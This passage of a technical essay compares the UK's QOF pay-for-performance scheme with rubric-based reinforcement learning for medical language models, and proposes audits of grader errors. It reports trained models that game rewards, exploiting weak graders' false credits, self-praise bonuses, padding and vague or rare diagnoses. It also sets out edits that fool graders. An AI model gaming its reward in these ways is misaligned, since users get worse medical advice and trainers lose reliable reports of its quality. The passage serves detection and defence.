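Some pairs should combine several facts, because patients with four or more conditions had by far the most exceptions in the QOF. An exception for one criterion shouldn't apply to others. A user who lives far from a hospital may be unable to get a routine scan there, but still needs to hear that chest pressure is an emergency.

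### Auditing the exceptions

The QOF's records suggest three routine checks. They are no guarantee against abuse, but they make it visible.

1. **Log every reason.** For each exception, record the criterion, the reason, the user's words that support it, and whether the author, a grader or a clinician made the decision. Keep all the reasons if there are several. The QOF's national data kept only the first, so Doran and colleagues could not measure informed dissent fully. Outsiders may soon see even less, because NHS Digital's *Announcement of methodological changes to Quality and Outcomes Framework* indicates that practice-level files with a breakdown by reason will no longer be part of the annual release.

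2. **Report the score with and without exclusions.** Lowrie and colleagues divided the number of patients who met a target by all eligible patients, including the excepted ones. For adults on epilepsy drugs in 2012–13, the median share with no seizures for a year was 57.4% by this measure, and the median exception rate was 25%. Leaving out the excepted patients would raise the figure to roughly 77%. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)*, a study of practices that left the scheme, also found that their shortfall in achievement became smaller when the scores included excepted patients. For a rubric, the equivalent is to publish both 0.75 and 0.60, along with the share of criteria that the program struck out. If graders still decide on exceptions answer by answer, a rising share during training is a warning that the model is learning to make excuses.

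3. **Follow the excluded cases.** Clinicians should read a sample of the answers and check both the exception and the advice that the user received instead. Scores on criteria kept out of training should appear separately for users with several illnesses, users who refuse treatment and users with few local services. If one criterion produces many exceptions, the author should rewrite it. If the same good reason keeps recurring, it belongs in the criterion's definition, where frailty now stands in the QOF's blood pressure indicators.

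## Checking that a credited criterion was really met

The QOF pays for what a practice records, and rubric training rewards what a grader finds in an answer. If the record or the grader is wrong, a practice or a model can earn credit without meeting the criterion.

### Blood pressure in the records

Ho and colleagues cite a study which found that blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically at the target and lower than readings from other times of the year. The study used the records of 107,148 patients from a period when the target for younger patients with hypertension was temporarily stricter. Prescribing of blood pressure drugs rose by 1.2 percentage points, which was part of what the scheme intended. But the share of patients recorded as exactly on the stricter target also rose, by 3.1 points to 16.6%.

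Repeat measurements rose by 8.8 points when a first reading missed the stricter target. Taking a second reading is often good practice because blood pressure varies from minute to minute, but it biases the record if doctors do so only when the first reading misses the target. Suppose a patient's blood pressure averages 142, the target is 140 or below, and separate readings vary with a standard deviation of 8. A single reading has a 40% chance of meeting the target. A doctor who keeps measuring until a reading meets the target has a 64% chance of getting one within two readings and a 79% chance within three.

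Some records may be invented. Pulse reported on government-funded research in which a manager described a GP who falsely recorded 48 blood pressure readings in 30 minutes. The researchers did not know how common this was, and the GPs' negotiating committee insisted that gaming was extremely rare.

*Fifteen years with patient choice and free establishment in Swedish primary healthcare* describes two payment schemes with different results. In a region that paid for diabetes care, more patients had a blood pressure just below the target, but there was no such increase in a region without the payment. Another scheme rewarded doctors for choosing narrow-spectrum antibiotics for children with respiratory infections. The share of these drugs rose, and researchers found no sign that doctors were prescribing more antibiotics overall to raise it. The results may differ because doctors can round down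 or repeat a blood pressure reading, which they can't do with a prescription.

Automating the measurement helps, though not completely. *Association of an Automated Blood Pressure Measurement Quality Improvement Program* compared about 1.5 million readings from 11 American clinics. Staff who measured by hand had learned to read to an even number, so 20% of their readings should have ended in zero, but 32.8% did. With automatic devices, 12.4% did, close to the expected 10%. However, readings of 138 were still more common than expected, especially as the last reading of a visit for some patients. This would happen if staff repeated high readings until one fell below 140, and an accurate device can't prevent that.

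### When a missing result counts as a failure

Better recording can also look like better control when nobody has distorted a reading, because the QOF counts unmeasured patients as uncontrolled:

recorded control = share of patients with a recent reading × share of those readings on target

Suppose a practice has readings for 80 of its 100 patients with hypertension, and 70% of those 80 are on target, so its recorded control rate is 56%. If it then measures 15 more patients and finds the same proportion on target, the recorded rate rises to 66.5%, although nobody's blood pressure has changed.

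The same effect works in reverse. *Impact of COVID-19 on recorded blood pressure screening and hypertension management* applied the QOF rules to the records of English practices from 2019 to 2023. Among patients under 80, the share recorded as treated to target fell from 71% to 47% during the pandemic. A one-third drop in the number of patients with a recent reading would produce this fall even if the share of measured patients who met the target had stayed the same. Some patients' blood pressure probably got worse, but the indicator alone cannot show how many.

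The rule is still useful because without it a practice could raise its score by not measuring patients it expected to fail. The remedy is to publish both factors in the formula along with their product. Ho and colleagues also recommend evaluating payment schemes with independent measurements where possible, instead of the data practices report for payment.

### A weak grader and a strong one

In rubric training, the model's answer is both the record and the advice, so the corresponding gap is between what the answer contains and what the grader credits. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured this gap by training the same model with two different graders.

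The model, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 12,519 medical questions with rubrics from RubricHub and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that costs considerably more to run. All other settings were identical. A panel of three more capable models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the verdicts but did not influence training.

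Before training, the researchers compared the verdicts of several possible graders with the panel's majority verdict on answers to 1,000 medical questions. A false positive is a criterion that the grader credits and the panel does not, and a false negative is the reverse. The columns for false positives and false negatives show shares of all verdicts. The last column is an estimate that assumes 30% of criteria are really met, which is close to the panel's figure for the base model.

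| Grader | Agreement with panel | False positives | False negatives | Estimated share of credits that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 14% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 7.7% | 1.4% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% | 56% |

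Most criteria are unmet at the start of training, so even a modest rate of false positives makes up a large part of the credit that the model receives. This can happen with a grader that agrees with the panel 83% of the time. Graders can also rank differently on wrong credits than on agreement. GPT-5-mini agrees with the panel slightly more often than GPT-OSS-20B, but more of its credits are wrong.

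Training makes false positives worse by selecting for them. If a grader wrongly credits a particular missing item in 5% of answers, a group of 16 answers will include at least one wrongly credited answer 56% of the time, and that answer will get a higher advantage than it should. Random mistakes would largely cancel out over many updates, but if certain wording regularly misleads the grader, the model learns to use it.

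### The exploitation rate

To track this during training, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the model on 300 questions after every 25 updates and looked only at newly credited criteria, which the training grader credits now but did not credit at the previous test. The exploitation rate is

weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Here is an invented example from a question about a child's fever.

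| Criterion | Weight | Credited at last test | Credited now | Panel members who reject it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says when to call an ambulance | 5 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Gives a paracetamol dose for the child's weight | 3 | No | Yes | 3 |
| Asks how old the child is | 2 | No | Yes | 2 |
| Recommends fluids | 2 | Yes | Yes | 3 |

The first three criteria are newly credited, with a total weight of 10. Of these, only the dose criterion, with a weight of 3, is rejected by all three panel members, so the rate is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%. The question about age doesn't count as wrong because one panel member accepts it. The fluids criterion may well have been credited by mistake too, but it is left out because it wasn't newly credited. Requiring all three members to reject a criterion makes the measure cautious, and the researchers regard their rates as lower bounds.

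With the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. In models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on medical questions with the weak grader, the rate rose about as much as in the smaller model.

The 65% rate covers only what changed since the last test, so it doesn't mean that two thirds of the model's whole reward was undeserved. By the panel's scoring, the medical model trained with the weak grader improved from a reward of 0.25 to 0.36, although it had reached 0.38 earlier. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the base model scored 21.4%, compared with 27.7% after training with the weak grader and 31.6% after training with the strong one. Training with the weak grader therefore still helped, though much of it was wasted.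 The researchers ran each combination only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

### Three kinds of mistaken credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four main runs and sorted them by type of mistake. The shares in the table are theirs, but the medical examples are invented.

| Mistake | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly earns credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
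| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | Says to stop ibuprofen and have a kidney blood test | "Stop taking ibuprofen." |
| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | Asks whether the user could be pregnant | "Some acne drugs are unsafe in pregnancy." |
| Accepts something related but different | 29.4% | Says to use an adrenaline injector at once for a severe allergic reaction | "Take an antihistamine for the allergic reaction." |

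The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind of mistake was almost the same for both and hardly changed during training. These proportions are approximate because language models also sorted the mistakes.

The most common mistake, at 32.9%, was crediting a criterion with several parts when the answer met only one. The grading instructions already said to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part, so stricter instructions may not help much. Splitting the criterion is more promising, because the grader then has to judge each part separately.

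The instructions also made an exception for criteria that contain "such as", "for example" or "including", which an answer can meet with just one of the listed examples. An answer that mentions only fainting therefore gets full credit on a criterion for "warning signs such as chest pain, fainting and breathlessness". An author who wants to require all three signs should write a separate criterion for each.

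### Credit for content that is not there

Graders sometimes credit a criterion when the required content is missing altogether, which *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) calls vacuous credit. In its example, a patient with a stent asks how often to attend check-ups and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met.

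One experiment tested how much a grader's verdict depends on the required content. GPT-5.5 took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and deleted whatever met the criterion, leaving the general remarks in place. As a control, it made a second version of each answer that kept the required content but removed some general remarks.

| Grader | Credit kept after deleting the required content | Credit kept after deleting general remarks |
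| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

With GPT-4o-mini, deleting the content that should have earned credit lowered the rate of credit by only 11 points more than deleting remarks irrelevant to the criterion. Some answers may never have contained that content, leaving nothing to delete, but then the original credit was a mistake.

Wrongly crediting a single criterion can make training favour an answer it should discourage. Suppose four answers earn rewards of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and the last reward includes 0.2 for something the answer never said. The GRPO advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, so the update favours the last answer. Without the false credit, its reward is 0.4 and the advantages are −1, +1, +1 and −1, so the update would make that answer less likely.

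Fan and Yoon's remedy is to ask the grader for three scores between 0 and 1 for each criterion:

credit = the lowest of (satisfaction, coverage, support)

Satisfaction is the grader's usual judgement of whether the answer meets the criterion, coverage is whether the answer contains the required information or action, and support is whether the evidence available for the task backs up the answer. If an answer doesn't include a question about where the stent patient lives, it should score 0 for coverage, so it earns no credit even if the grader judges the criterion met. An answer that gives the required number but gets it wrong has coverage but should score low on satisfaction.

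The same grader gives all three scores, so it could make the same mistake three times. MetaRubric therefore adds a check that does not rely on the grader's judgment. A small language model reads only the answer and takes a multiple-choice quiz on the facts the answer should contain. The quiz leaves out questions that the small model can get right without reading anything.

Compared with GRPO and an ordinary fixed grader, the full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, by 6 to 20 points, and scores on HealthBench Hard by 2.5 to 3.2 points. The method also revises the rubric during training, so these gains can't all be due to stricter grading.

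### Graders with a known bias

A grader may also reward something that has nothing to do with the criteria. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by deliberately adding a bias. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench with an ordinary grader and a second grader that added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a particular irrelevant feature. They recorded the two scores separately, so they could see when the model began to optimize for the bonus.

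| Training | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 42.8 |
| No added bias | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 44.4 |
| Bonus for phrases of blessing | 43.2 |
| Bonus for praising its own answer | 36.1 |

Training with a bonus for self-praise left the model worse than it was before. A bonus for a particular format did not do this in the medical runs, because the model never began to exploit it. An artificial bonus of this size is probably easier for a model to find than most real biases, so the experiment shows that a bias can make a model worse but doesn't show how often that happens.

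How soon a model starts exploiting a bias seems to depend on whether the rewarded habit already tends to occur in good answers. In a parallel experiment on following instructions, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers, and the model was exploiting them by about step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful answers, and the model began exploiting it only around step 478, so an audit at step 400 would have found no problem.

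Similar problems arise when the grader only has to recognise a diagnosis. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, trained a model on 959 pathology cases to list possible diagnoses, which a larger model compared with the correct one. The trained model learned to add rare diseases to every case, and some of its diagnoses were impossible for the patient's sex. The grader also favoured vague diagnoses that could match many diseases. A diagnosis of "skin tumour", for example, would be correct for most patients who have one but gives doctors almost no useful information.

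The researchers added a penalty for diagnoses that contradict the case or basic medical knowledge. To catch vague diagnoses, they used the alternatives rejected in the original case reports. A diagnosis that also matches most of these wrong alternatives is too broad to earn credit. Only 384 of the 959 cases had such a list, but a rubric author could write one for any question that has a definite diagnosis.

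### What agreement between graders cannot show

Most of this evidence relies on language models to check other language models. The members of Scale AI's panel agreed with one another on 95% to 97% of medical criteria, which shows they are consistent, but they could all be wrong in the same way.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders' judgments with those of medical experts on about 3,200 criteria. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria and is 100 for perfect agreement. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, similar to the agreement between human experts on such tasks. The strong training grader scored 80.2 and the weak one 76.3.

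By this test, the panel was no more accurate than the strong grader whose mistakes it was supposed to find, so some of the 15% to 21% of new credits that it rejected may have been deserved. The weak grader was only four points behind the strong one, yet training with it led to a far higher exploitation rate. The expert marks were for answers by older models that had not trained against any of these graders. A grader's accuracy on such answers is a poor guide to how it will perform once a model has learned its weaknesses.

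Different graders can also reward the same bad habit. In Wang and colleagues' instruction-following experiment, the model that learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 for the model trained without added bias. But on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares answers, the self-praising model scored higher, by 10.5 to 8.5. The researchers suspect that the evaluating model also preferred self-praise. Choosing graders from different companies reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the graders may have learned from similar text.

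The rubric would still be incomplete even if the grading were perfect. Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers from the model trained with the strong grader met more criteria, but that judges who did not see the rubric considered them worse overall.

### Choosing, testing and auditing a grader

The following procedure combines the checks above. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Collect answers from the base model and have two clinicians mark criteria from the actual training rubrics, without seeing any grader's verdict. A third settles disagreements. Use one criterion per answer where possible, because mistakes on the same answer tend to go together.

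2. Compare graders by the share of their credits that the clinicians reject, and look separately at criteria for urgent care and dangerous drugs. With 300 credited criteria, of which 10% are wrong, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points either way. Report false negatives too, since a grader that credits nothing has no false positives.

3. Try to fool the chosen grader before training starts. The edits below cover the mistakes described above.

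| Edit | Correct result |
| --- | --- |
| Delete the required content and keep the general remarks | Loses credit |
| Delete a general remark and keep the required content | Keeps credit |
| Delete half of a two-part requirement | Loses credit |
| Replace the required drug with a related one | Loses credit |
| Add a sentence praising the answer | No change |
| Add three rare diseases to a correct diagnosis | No gain |
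| Replace a precise diagnosis with a broad category | Loses credit |

4. Fix the criteria that fail. Split compound ones and name the action the answer must take, for example "asks where the patient lives" instead of "considers the patient's location". Have the grader quote the words that earn the credit, and let a program check that they appear in the answer. This catches invented quotations, but a clinician still has to judge whether a real quotation meets the criterion.

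5. Calculate the exploitation rate throughout training, with graders from other companies and questions kept out of training. This needs few extra calls. Scale AI's medical run involved about a million graded answers, while checking 300 answers with three graders at 20 points in training takes 18,000 calls, or about 2% as many. Each of those calls costs more because the panel's models are larger.

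6. At each audit, have clinicians read a random sample of the new credits, including some that every grader accepts. Reading only the disputed ones would miss the mistakes that all the graders share.

Suppose the panel rejects 200 of 1,000 equally weighted new credits and accepts 800. Clinicians read 50 from each group and find that 45 of the rejected credits and 5 of the accepted ones are wrong. Scaled up, about 180 of the rejected credits and 80 of the accepted ones are wrong. The true error rate is therefore about 26%, not the panel's 20%, and nearly a third of the wrong credits are ones that no grader questioned.

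## Measuring the care that the rubric does not score

Even a perfect grader checks only what the rubric lists. The effect of rewarding those items on unscored care depends on whether the two compete for a limited resource, such as a doctor's time or a reader's attention.

### Paying for one task of two

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991. In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying more for a measured task draws effort away from the others, so a fixed wage may serve the employer better. One of their examples is a teacher who is paid according to pupils' test scores and spends less time encouraging curiosity.

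Here is an invented medical version. A doctor has ten units of effort. An amount *x* goes to a paid activity, such as recording blood pressure, and the remaining *y* goes to an unpaid one, such as listening. The value to patients is ln *x* + ln *y*, where the logarithms mean that each extra unit of effort helps less than the one before. The doctor cares about both income and patients, and chooses the split that maximises

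0.3*x* + *m*(ln *x* + ln *y*)

where *m* is the weight the doctor gives to patients.

| Situation | *x* (paid) | *y* (unpaid) | Value to patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No payment | 5.00 | 5.00 | 3.22 |
| Payment, *m* = 1 | 7.68 | 2.32 | 2.88 |
| Payment, *m* = 0.1 | 9.68 | 0.32 | 1.14 |

In both cases the paid activity increases and patients lose, so payment would look like a success if only *x* were measured. Patients lose much more when the doctor gives them little weight. The loss depends on total effort staying at ten. If payment with *m* = 1 also made the doctor work harder, 12.5 units of effort would bring the value to patients back to 3.22.

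With a language model, the limited resource is the reader's attention, not the model's effort. In one example from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the instruction to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters, or about 360 words. If a tenth of the remaining readers stopped reading with every hundred words, about a third would never reach it. Accuracy also falls as an answer gets longer, because every added claim may be wrong.

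Rubric training has no equivalent of *m*. The closest thing is the KL penalty, but it protects bad habits as well as good ones.

### Unincentivised care in English practices

The best evidence on unincentivised care, meaning care that a payment scheme does not reward, comes from Doran and colleagues' 2011 study of 148 English practices. They started with 428 published indicators and rejected those that they could not measure from practice records or that had changed during the period for other reasons. That left 42 indicators, 23 that the QOF paid for and 19 that it did not. They divided both sets into measurement, such as blood tests, and prescribing, which included vaccination.

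The QOF began everywhere at once, so the researchers had no practices outside the scheme to use as a comparison. Instead, they projected each activity's 2000–03 trend forward and compared the projection with the records of 653,500 patients. They left out 2003–04, when practices already knew what the scheme would reward.

The projection assumes that the odds of receiving care (the share of patients who get it divided by the share who don't) grow by a constant factor each year. If a rate rises from 50% to 60% in one year, the odds rise from 1 to 1.5. The same factor gives 69% and 77% in the next two years. The rate rises more slowly as it approaches 100% and never passes it, whereas a straight line would reach 100% in five years.

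| Type of activity | Number of indicators | Gap from projection, year one (points) | Gap from projection, year three (points) | Actual change from year one to year three (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incentivised measurement | 17 | +14.5 | +3.9 | +1.9 |
| Unincentivised measurement | 9 | +0.3 | −5.6 | +6.3 |
| Incentivised prescribing | 6 | +4.3 | +2.9 | +2.6 |
| Unincentivised prescribing | 10 | −0.9 | −1.7 | +1.2 |

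In the first year, neither unincentivised group differed significantly from its projection. By the third, both were significantly below projection because care was still improving, but more slowly than before. In 2002–03, for example, 46% of patients with hypertension had a blood glucose result on record. By 2006–07 the figure was 78%, below the 91% projected from the earlier trend.

The main weakness is the projection, which is based on three yearly measurements. When the researchers used the first two to predict the third, the errors were small. But this tested the projection only one year ahead, and the main result is a projection four years ahead.

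Between the first and third years, the incentivised measurements also fell relative to their projection, by 10.6 points, compared with 5.9 for the unincentivised ones. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from projections that were too steep. The 9.5-point gap between the two groups in year three is more reliable, but payment could have produced it by raising incentivised care without holding back unincentivised care.

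The groups also differed before the scheme began. Incentivised measurements were improving fastest, while unincentivised prescribing was at the highest level and improving slowest. The study does not cover intermediate outcomes, because the researchers could not find any unincentivised ones.

Wharam, Serumaga and Soumerai criticised the study. In their reply, Doran and colleagues agreed that a trial would have been better, but pointed out that Serumaga and Soumerai had used the same kind of time series in their own study of the QOF. Doran and colleagues also noted that their projection levelled off at high rates, and that most laboratory results enter the record electronically, whatever the doctor's recording habits. They added that guidelines recommended all 42 activities, and that some had been left out of the QOF for political or practical reasons. They wrote that it would be "an extraordinary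 coincidence" if doctors had, for some unrelated reason, started to favour the incentivised activities just as payment began.

The point about laboratory results is convincing. Of the nine unincentivised measurements, the seven blood tests all fell significantly below projection. Blood pressure recording in younger adults followed its projected trend, and weight recording in patients with osteoarthritis rose 11.6 points above its own. The argument from coincidence is weaker, because unincentivised care showed no overall shortfall in the year payment began.

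No second study confirms the result. Ho and colleagues report that unincentivised indicators were a median of 1.9 points below projection after three years, but all 19 of those indicators come from this same study.

### Continuity, staff accounts and spillovers

Continuity of care, which means seeing a doctor who already knows you, is harder to extract from records. Ho and colleagues cite a survey by Campbell and colleagues (2009) of patients before and after the QOF began. Continuity became significantly worse, though the change was small. A before-and-after survey can't separate the scheme's effects from those of other changes in general practice at the time.

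*A pay for performance scheme in primary care* (Khan, Rudoler and colleagues, 2020) combined 18 studies based mainly on interviews and focus groups. Most staff in these studies valued continuity and care for the whole person, and felt that the 2004 changes had harmed both. They also described losing autonomy and feeling managed from above. The synthesis lists higher standards in basic care and more attention to neglected areas as benefits.

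These accounts can't show how much care patients lost, but they help explain how the loss could happen. Doran and colleagues suggest that the reminders about QOF items that the practice's computer displayed during the consultation may have drawn the doctor's attention away from whatever the patient had come to discuss.

Payment can also improve care that it doesn't cover. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which paying for an activity in one group of patients was associated with more of it in other groups. The activities were recording risk factors and advising patients to stop smoking. A practice that sets up a routine for some patients may find it easier to use the routine for everyone.

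Such spillovers did not always occur. The QOF paid for cholesterol tests in patients with heart disease, diabetes or stroke. In the 2011 study, rates of the same test were 2.1 points below projection for patients with hypertension and 9.5 points below for those with peripheral arterial disease.

Spillovers are probably stronger in models, because every update changes parameters that the model uses for all questions. A habit of asking for missing facts, or of adding unnecessary lists, could spread from questions where it earns points to other questions.

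### Better by the rubric, worse without it

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how training a medical model with their strong grader affected qualities the rubric does not score. They compared the trained model's answers with the base model's on 500 questions. Three frontier models judged each pair of answers with the rubric and then separately without it. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model's on 78.4% when they did not.

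The graders without a rubric also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column shows the change when the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
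| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Only completeness, the quality that a checklist measures best, improved clearly. The overall score fell by about twice as much with the weak grader.

The 78.4% depends partly on the graders' prompt, which told them that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter answer with none. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of its trained models beat the base model in 14% of comparisons with this prompt, but in 65% with a different one. The fall in factual correctness is more worrying than the exact share of preferences, because users want correct answers whatever length they prefer.

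On HealthBench, the graders without a rubric still favoured the base model, but only in 57% of the pairs where neither judging method gave a tie. The researchers link this weaker pattern to HealthBench's rubric, which better balances things to include and things to avoid. But these graders never saw that rubric and the model never trained on it, so its balance can't explain why they were less critical of the trained model. Length is a likelier explanation, since the trained model's answers were 1.7 times as long as the base model's on HealthBench and nearly three times as long on the other questions.

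### Things to include and things to avoid

To see what the training rubrics rewarded, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. Criteria for things to include carried 90.2% of the weight, criteria for things to avoid carried 8.6%, and the rest was unclassified. The table shows the main types and how well each model's answers met them.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met by base model | Met by trained model |
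| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| **All things to include** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Makes no false statement | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids a specific fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All things to avoid** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

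This imbalance is understandable, because a rubric's author can list the facts that a good answer contains but not every way in which an answer might mislead someone. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, improved most, but the graders' safety scores fell slightly, perhaps because a model can add the same disclaimer to any answer, whether or not its advice is safe.

The researchers also followed answers to the same questions through training. Answers that met more of the criteria for what to include were usually longer (a correlation of 0.53) and tended to contain more false claims (0.20), but the share of their claims that were false was about the same (−0.01). If a tenth of claims are false, an answer with 20 claims contains two errors and one with 50 contains five. These correlations come from a single training run, so they don't prove that the criteria caused the errors.

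Doran and colleagues saw a similar risk in the QOF. Six of their ten unincentivised prescribing indicators concerned things to avoid, such as giving beta blockers to patients with asthma. They suggest that the scheme's focus on recommended care may have diverted attention from safety.

Their own figures give this little support. Only one of the six indicators fell significantly below projection, by 0.3 points, and avoiding antibiotics for coughs and similar infections did better than projected. Four of the six were at 97% or higher, so they were unlikely to fall much by 2006–07 unless doctors had become careless. The biggest shortfall, 12.8 points, was in drug treatment for osteoporosis, which doctors should have given. The doctors seem to have left out useful care, as one would expect if they were short of time. The model had no such limit and added things its readers did not need.

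### Missing criteria or additive scoring

Researchers disagree about why a model can score higher on a rubric while its answers get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to missing criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also warns that incomplete rubrics can lead to reward hacking on qualities that nobody measures. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes most of the decline to adding up the criteria, because grouping them without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness.

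That experiment shows that summing the criteria does harm, but about two thirds of the loss remained. The same paper also points to missing criteria. Its medical rubrics had no criterion against obscuring the decision with extra material or recommending a needless, risky test, so neither reduced the model's reward.

Adding the missing criteria may not be enough. Ryu and colleagues added two general criteria to a weighted sum, requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. The trained model's win rate against the base model rose only from 3.1% to 4.3%. Giving more weight to existing criteria for things to avoid raised it to 8.5%. The added criteria may have had little effect because, under GRPO, a criterion that all 16 answers to a question fail doesn't change which answers the update favours. If every answer contains some padding, for example, they all fail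 the criterion that every part must be necessary.

Results from science questions also suggest that the weighted sum is only part of the problem. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the science criteria required real derivations, and naming an item without discussing it left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 tests. Appropriateness still fell by 11.2 points. Regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 of those points, while ProRubric, which also rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5. Adding correct but unrequested material raised the weighted sum in science too, by 10.8 points, and made the answers more redundant.

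The two explanations are compatible. If no criterion covers padding, an answer loses no points for it, and under a summed score it gains points whenever the padding happens to satisfy another criterion. Grouping the criteria reduces that gain but does not penalize padding. A designer should therefore group the criteria and also state what would make an answer fail. ProRubric's failure clauses state this, although removing them reduced performance by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

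### Rewarding precision

The weighted sum measures what search engineers call recall, the share of the wanted material that an answer contains. It ignores precision, the share of the answer that is worth having. Ryu and colleagues propose a reward called FORK that combines them:

1. A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence and drops greetings and headings.
2. The grader decides which units help to meet each criterion. Each criterion has one point of credit, which those units share equally.
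3. The grader sets a threshold, and a unit counts as necessary if its total credit reaches it.
4. The grader separately checks whether each unit is factually correct.
5. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and correct.

The reward is then

(1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

where β sets the importance of recall. At β = 1 this is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either number is low.

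In the chest-pain example, answer X included the advice to call an ambulance but met only three of the six criteria, while answer Z met every criterion except that one. Suppose every sentence of X is necessary and correct, but only 30% of Z's sentences are. The better answer, X, then scores 0.67 and Z scores 0.44.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions from RubricHub. The "direct comparison" method has a grader compare each answer with one from the base model and rewards the answer if the grader prefers it.

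| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Preferred to base model | Preferred to base model on HealthBench | Length (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | | | 2,432 |
| Weighted sum | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 7.1% | 9,195 |
| Direct comparison | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 71.6% | 3,584 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 74.1% | 3,533 |

FORK kept about three quarters of the weighted sum's gain in recall, with answers less than half as long. With β = 1.25, it matched the weighted sum's recall of 35.8%, and its precision was still 49.0%. That version also met 42.9% of the criteria for things to avoid, compared with 40.4% for the base model and 37.2% for the weighted sum.

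Direct comparison nearly matched FORK on preference with a much simpler method, though it gained less recall. FORK's margin over other methods also depends on the prompt. A version in which the grader judged necessity directly, without sharing out credit, won 44.0% of comparisons with the first prompt and 84.6% with the second. Full FORK won 84.8% with the second prompt, so its advantage over this version almost disappeared.

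One danger of a precision reward in medicine is that it still lets easy criteria make up for missing a critical one. If Z stated its five points in five accurate sentences, its precision would be 1 and its score 0.91, well above X's.

The other danger is that a sentence counts as "necessary" only if it helps meet the rubric. If the rubric's author forgot to include a criterion for calling an ambulance, a sentence telling the man to call one would count as padding and lower the answer's reward, whereas a weighted sum would ignore it. Even a warning that the rubric does cover might lose credit if the answer gave it at both the start and the end, since the two sentences would share a single point.

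Necessity is also hard to judge. The training grader's judgments correlated with those of stronger models at 0.53 for necessity, compared with 0.70 for factual correctness. A designer who uses this reward should exempt urgent warnings from the necessity test and have clinicians read a sample of the sentences the grader marks as unnecessary.

### Adjusting scores for length

Evaluators can also make padding visible by charging for it. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, recent evaluations of frontier models on HealthBench penalize longer answers. A simple version of such a score is

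adjusted score = score − price × extra length

where the extra length is measured against a reference, such as the base model's answer to the same question. The difficulty lies in choosing the price. If training raises a score from 60 to 66 and the average length from 2,000 to 8,000 characters, the new model looks better at half a point per thousand characters and worse at two points.

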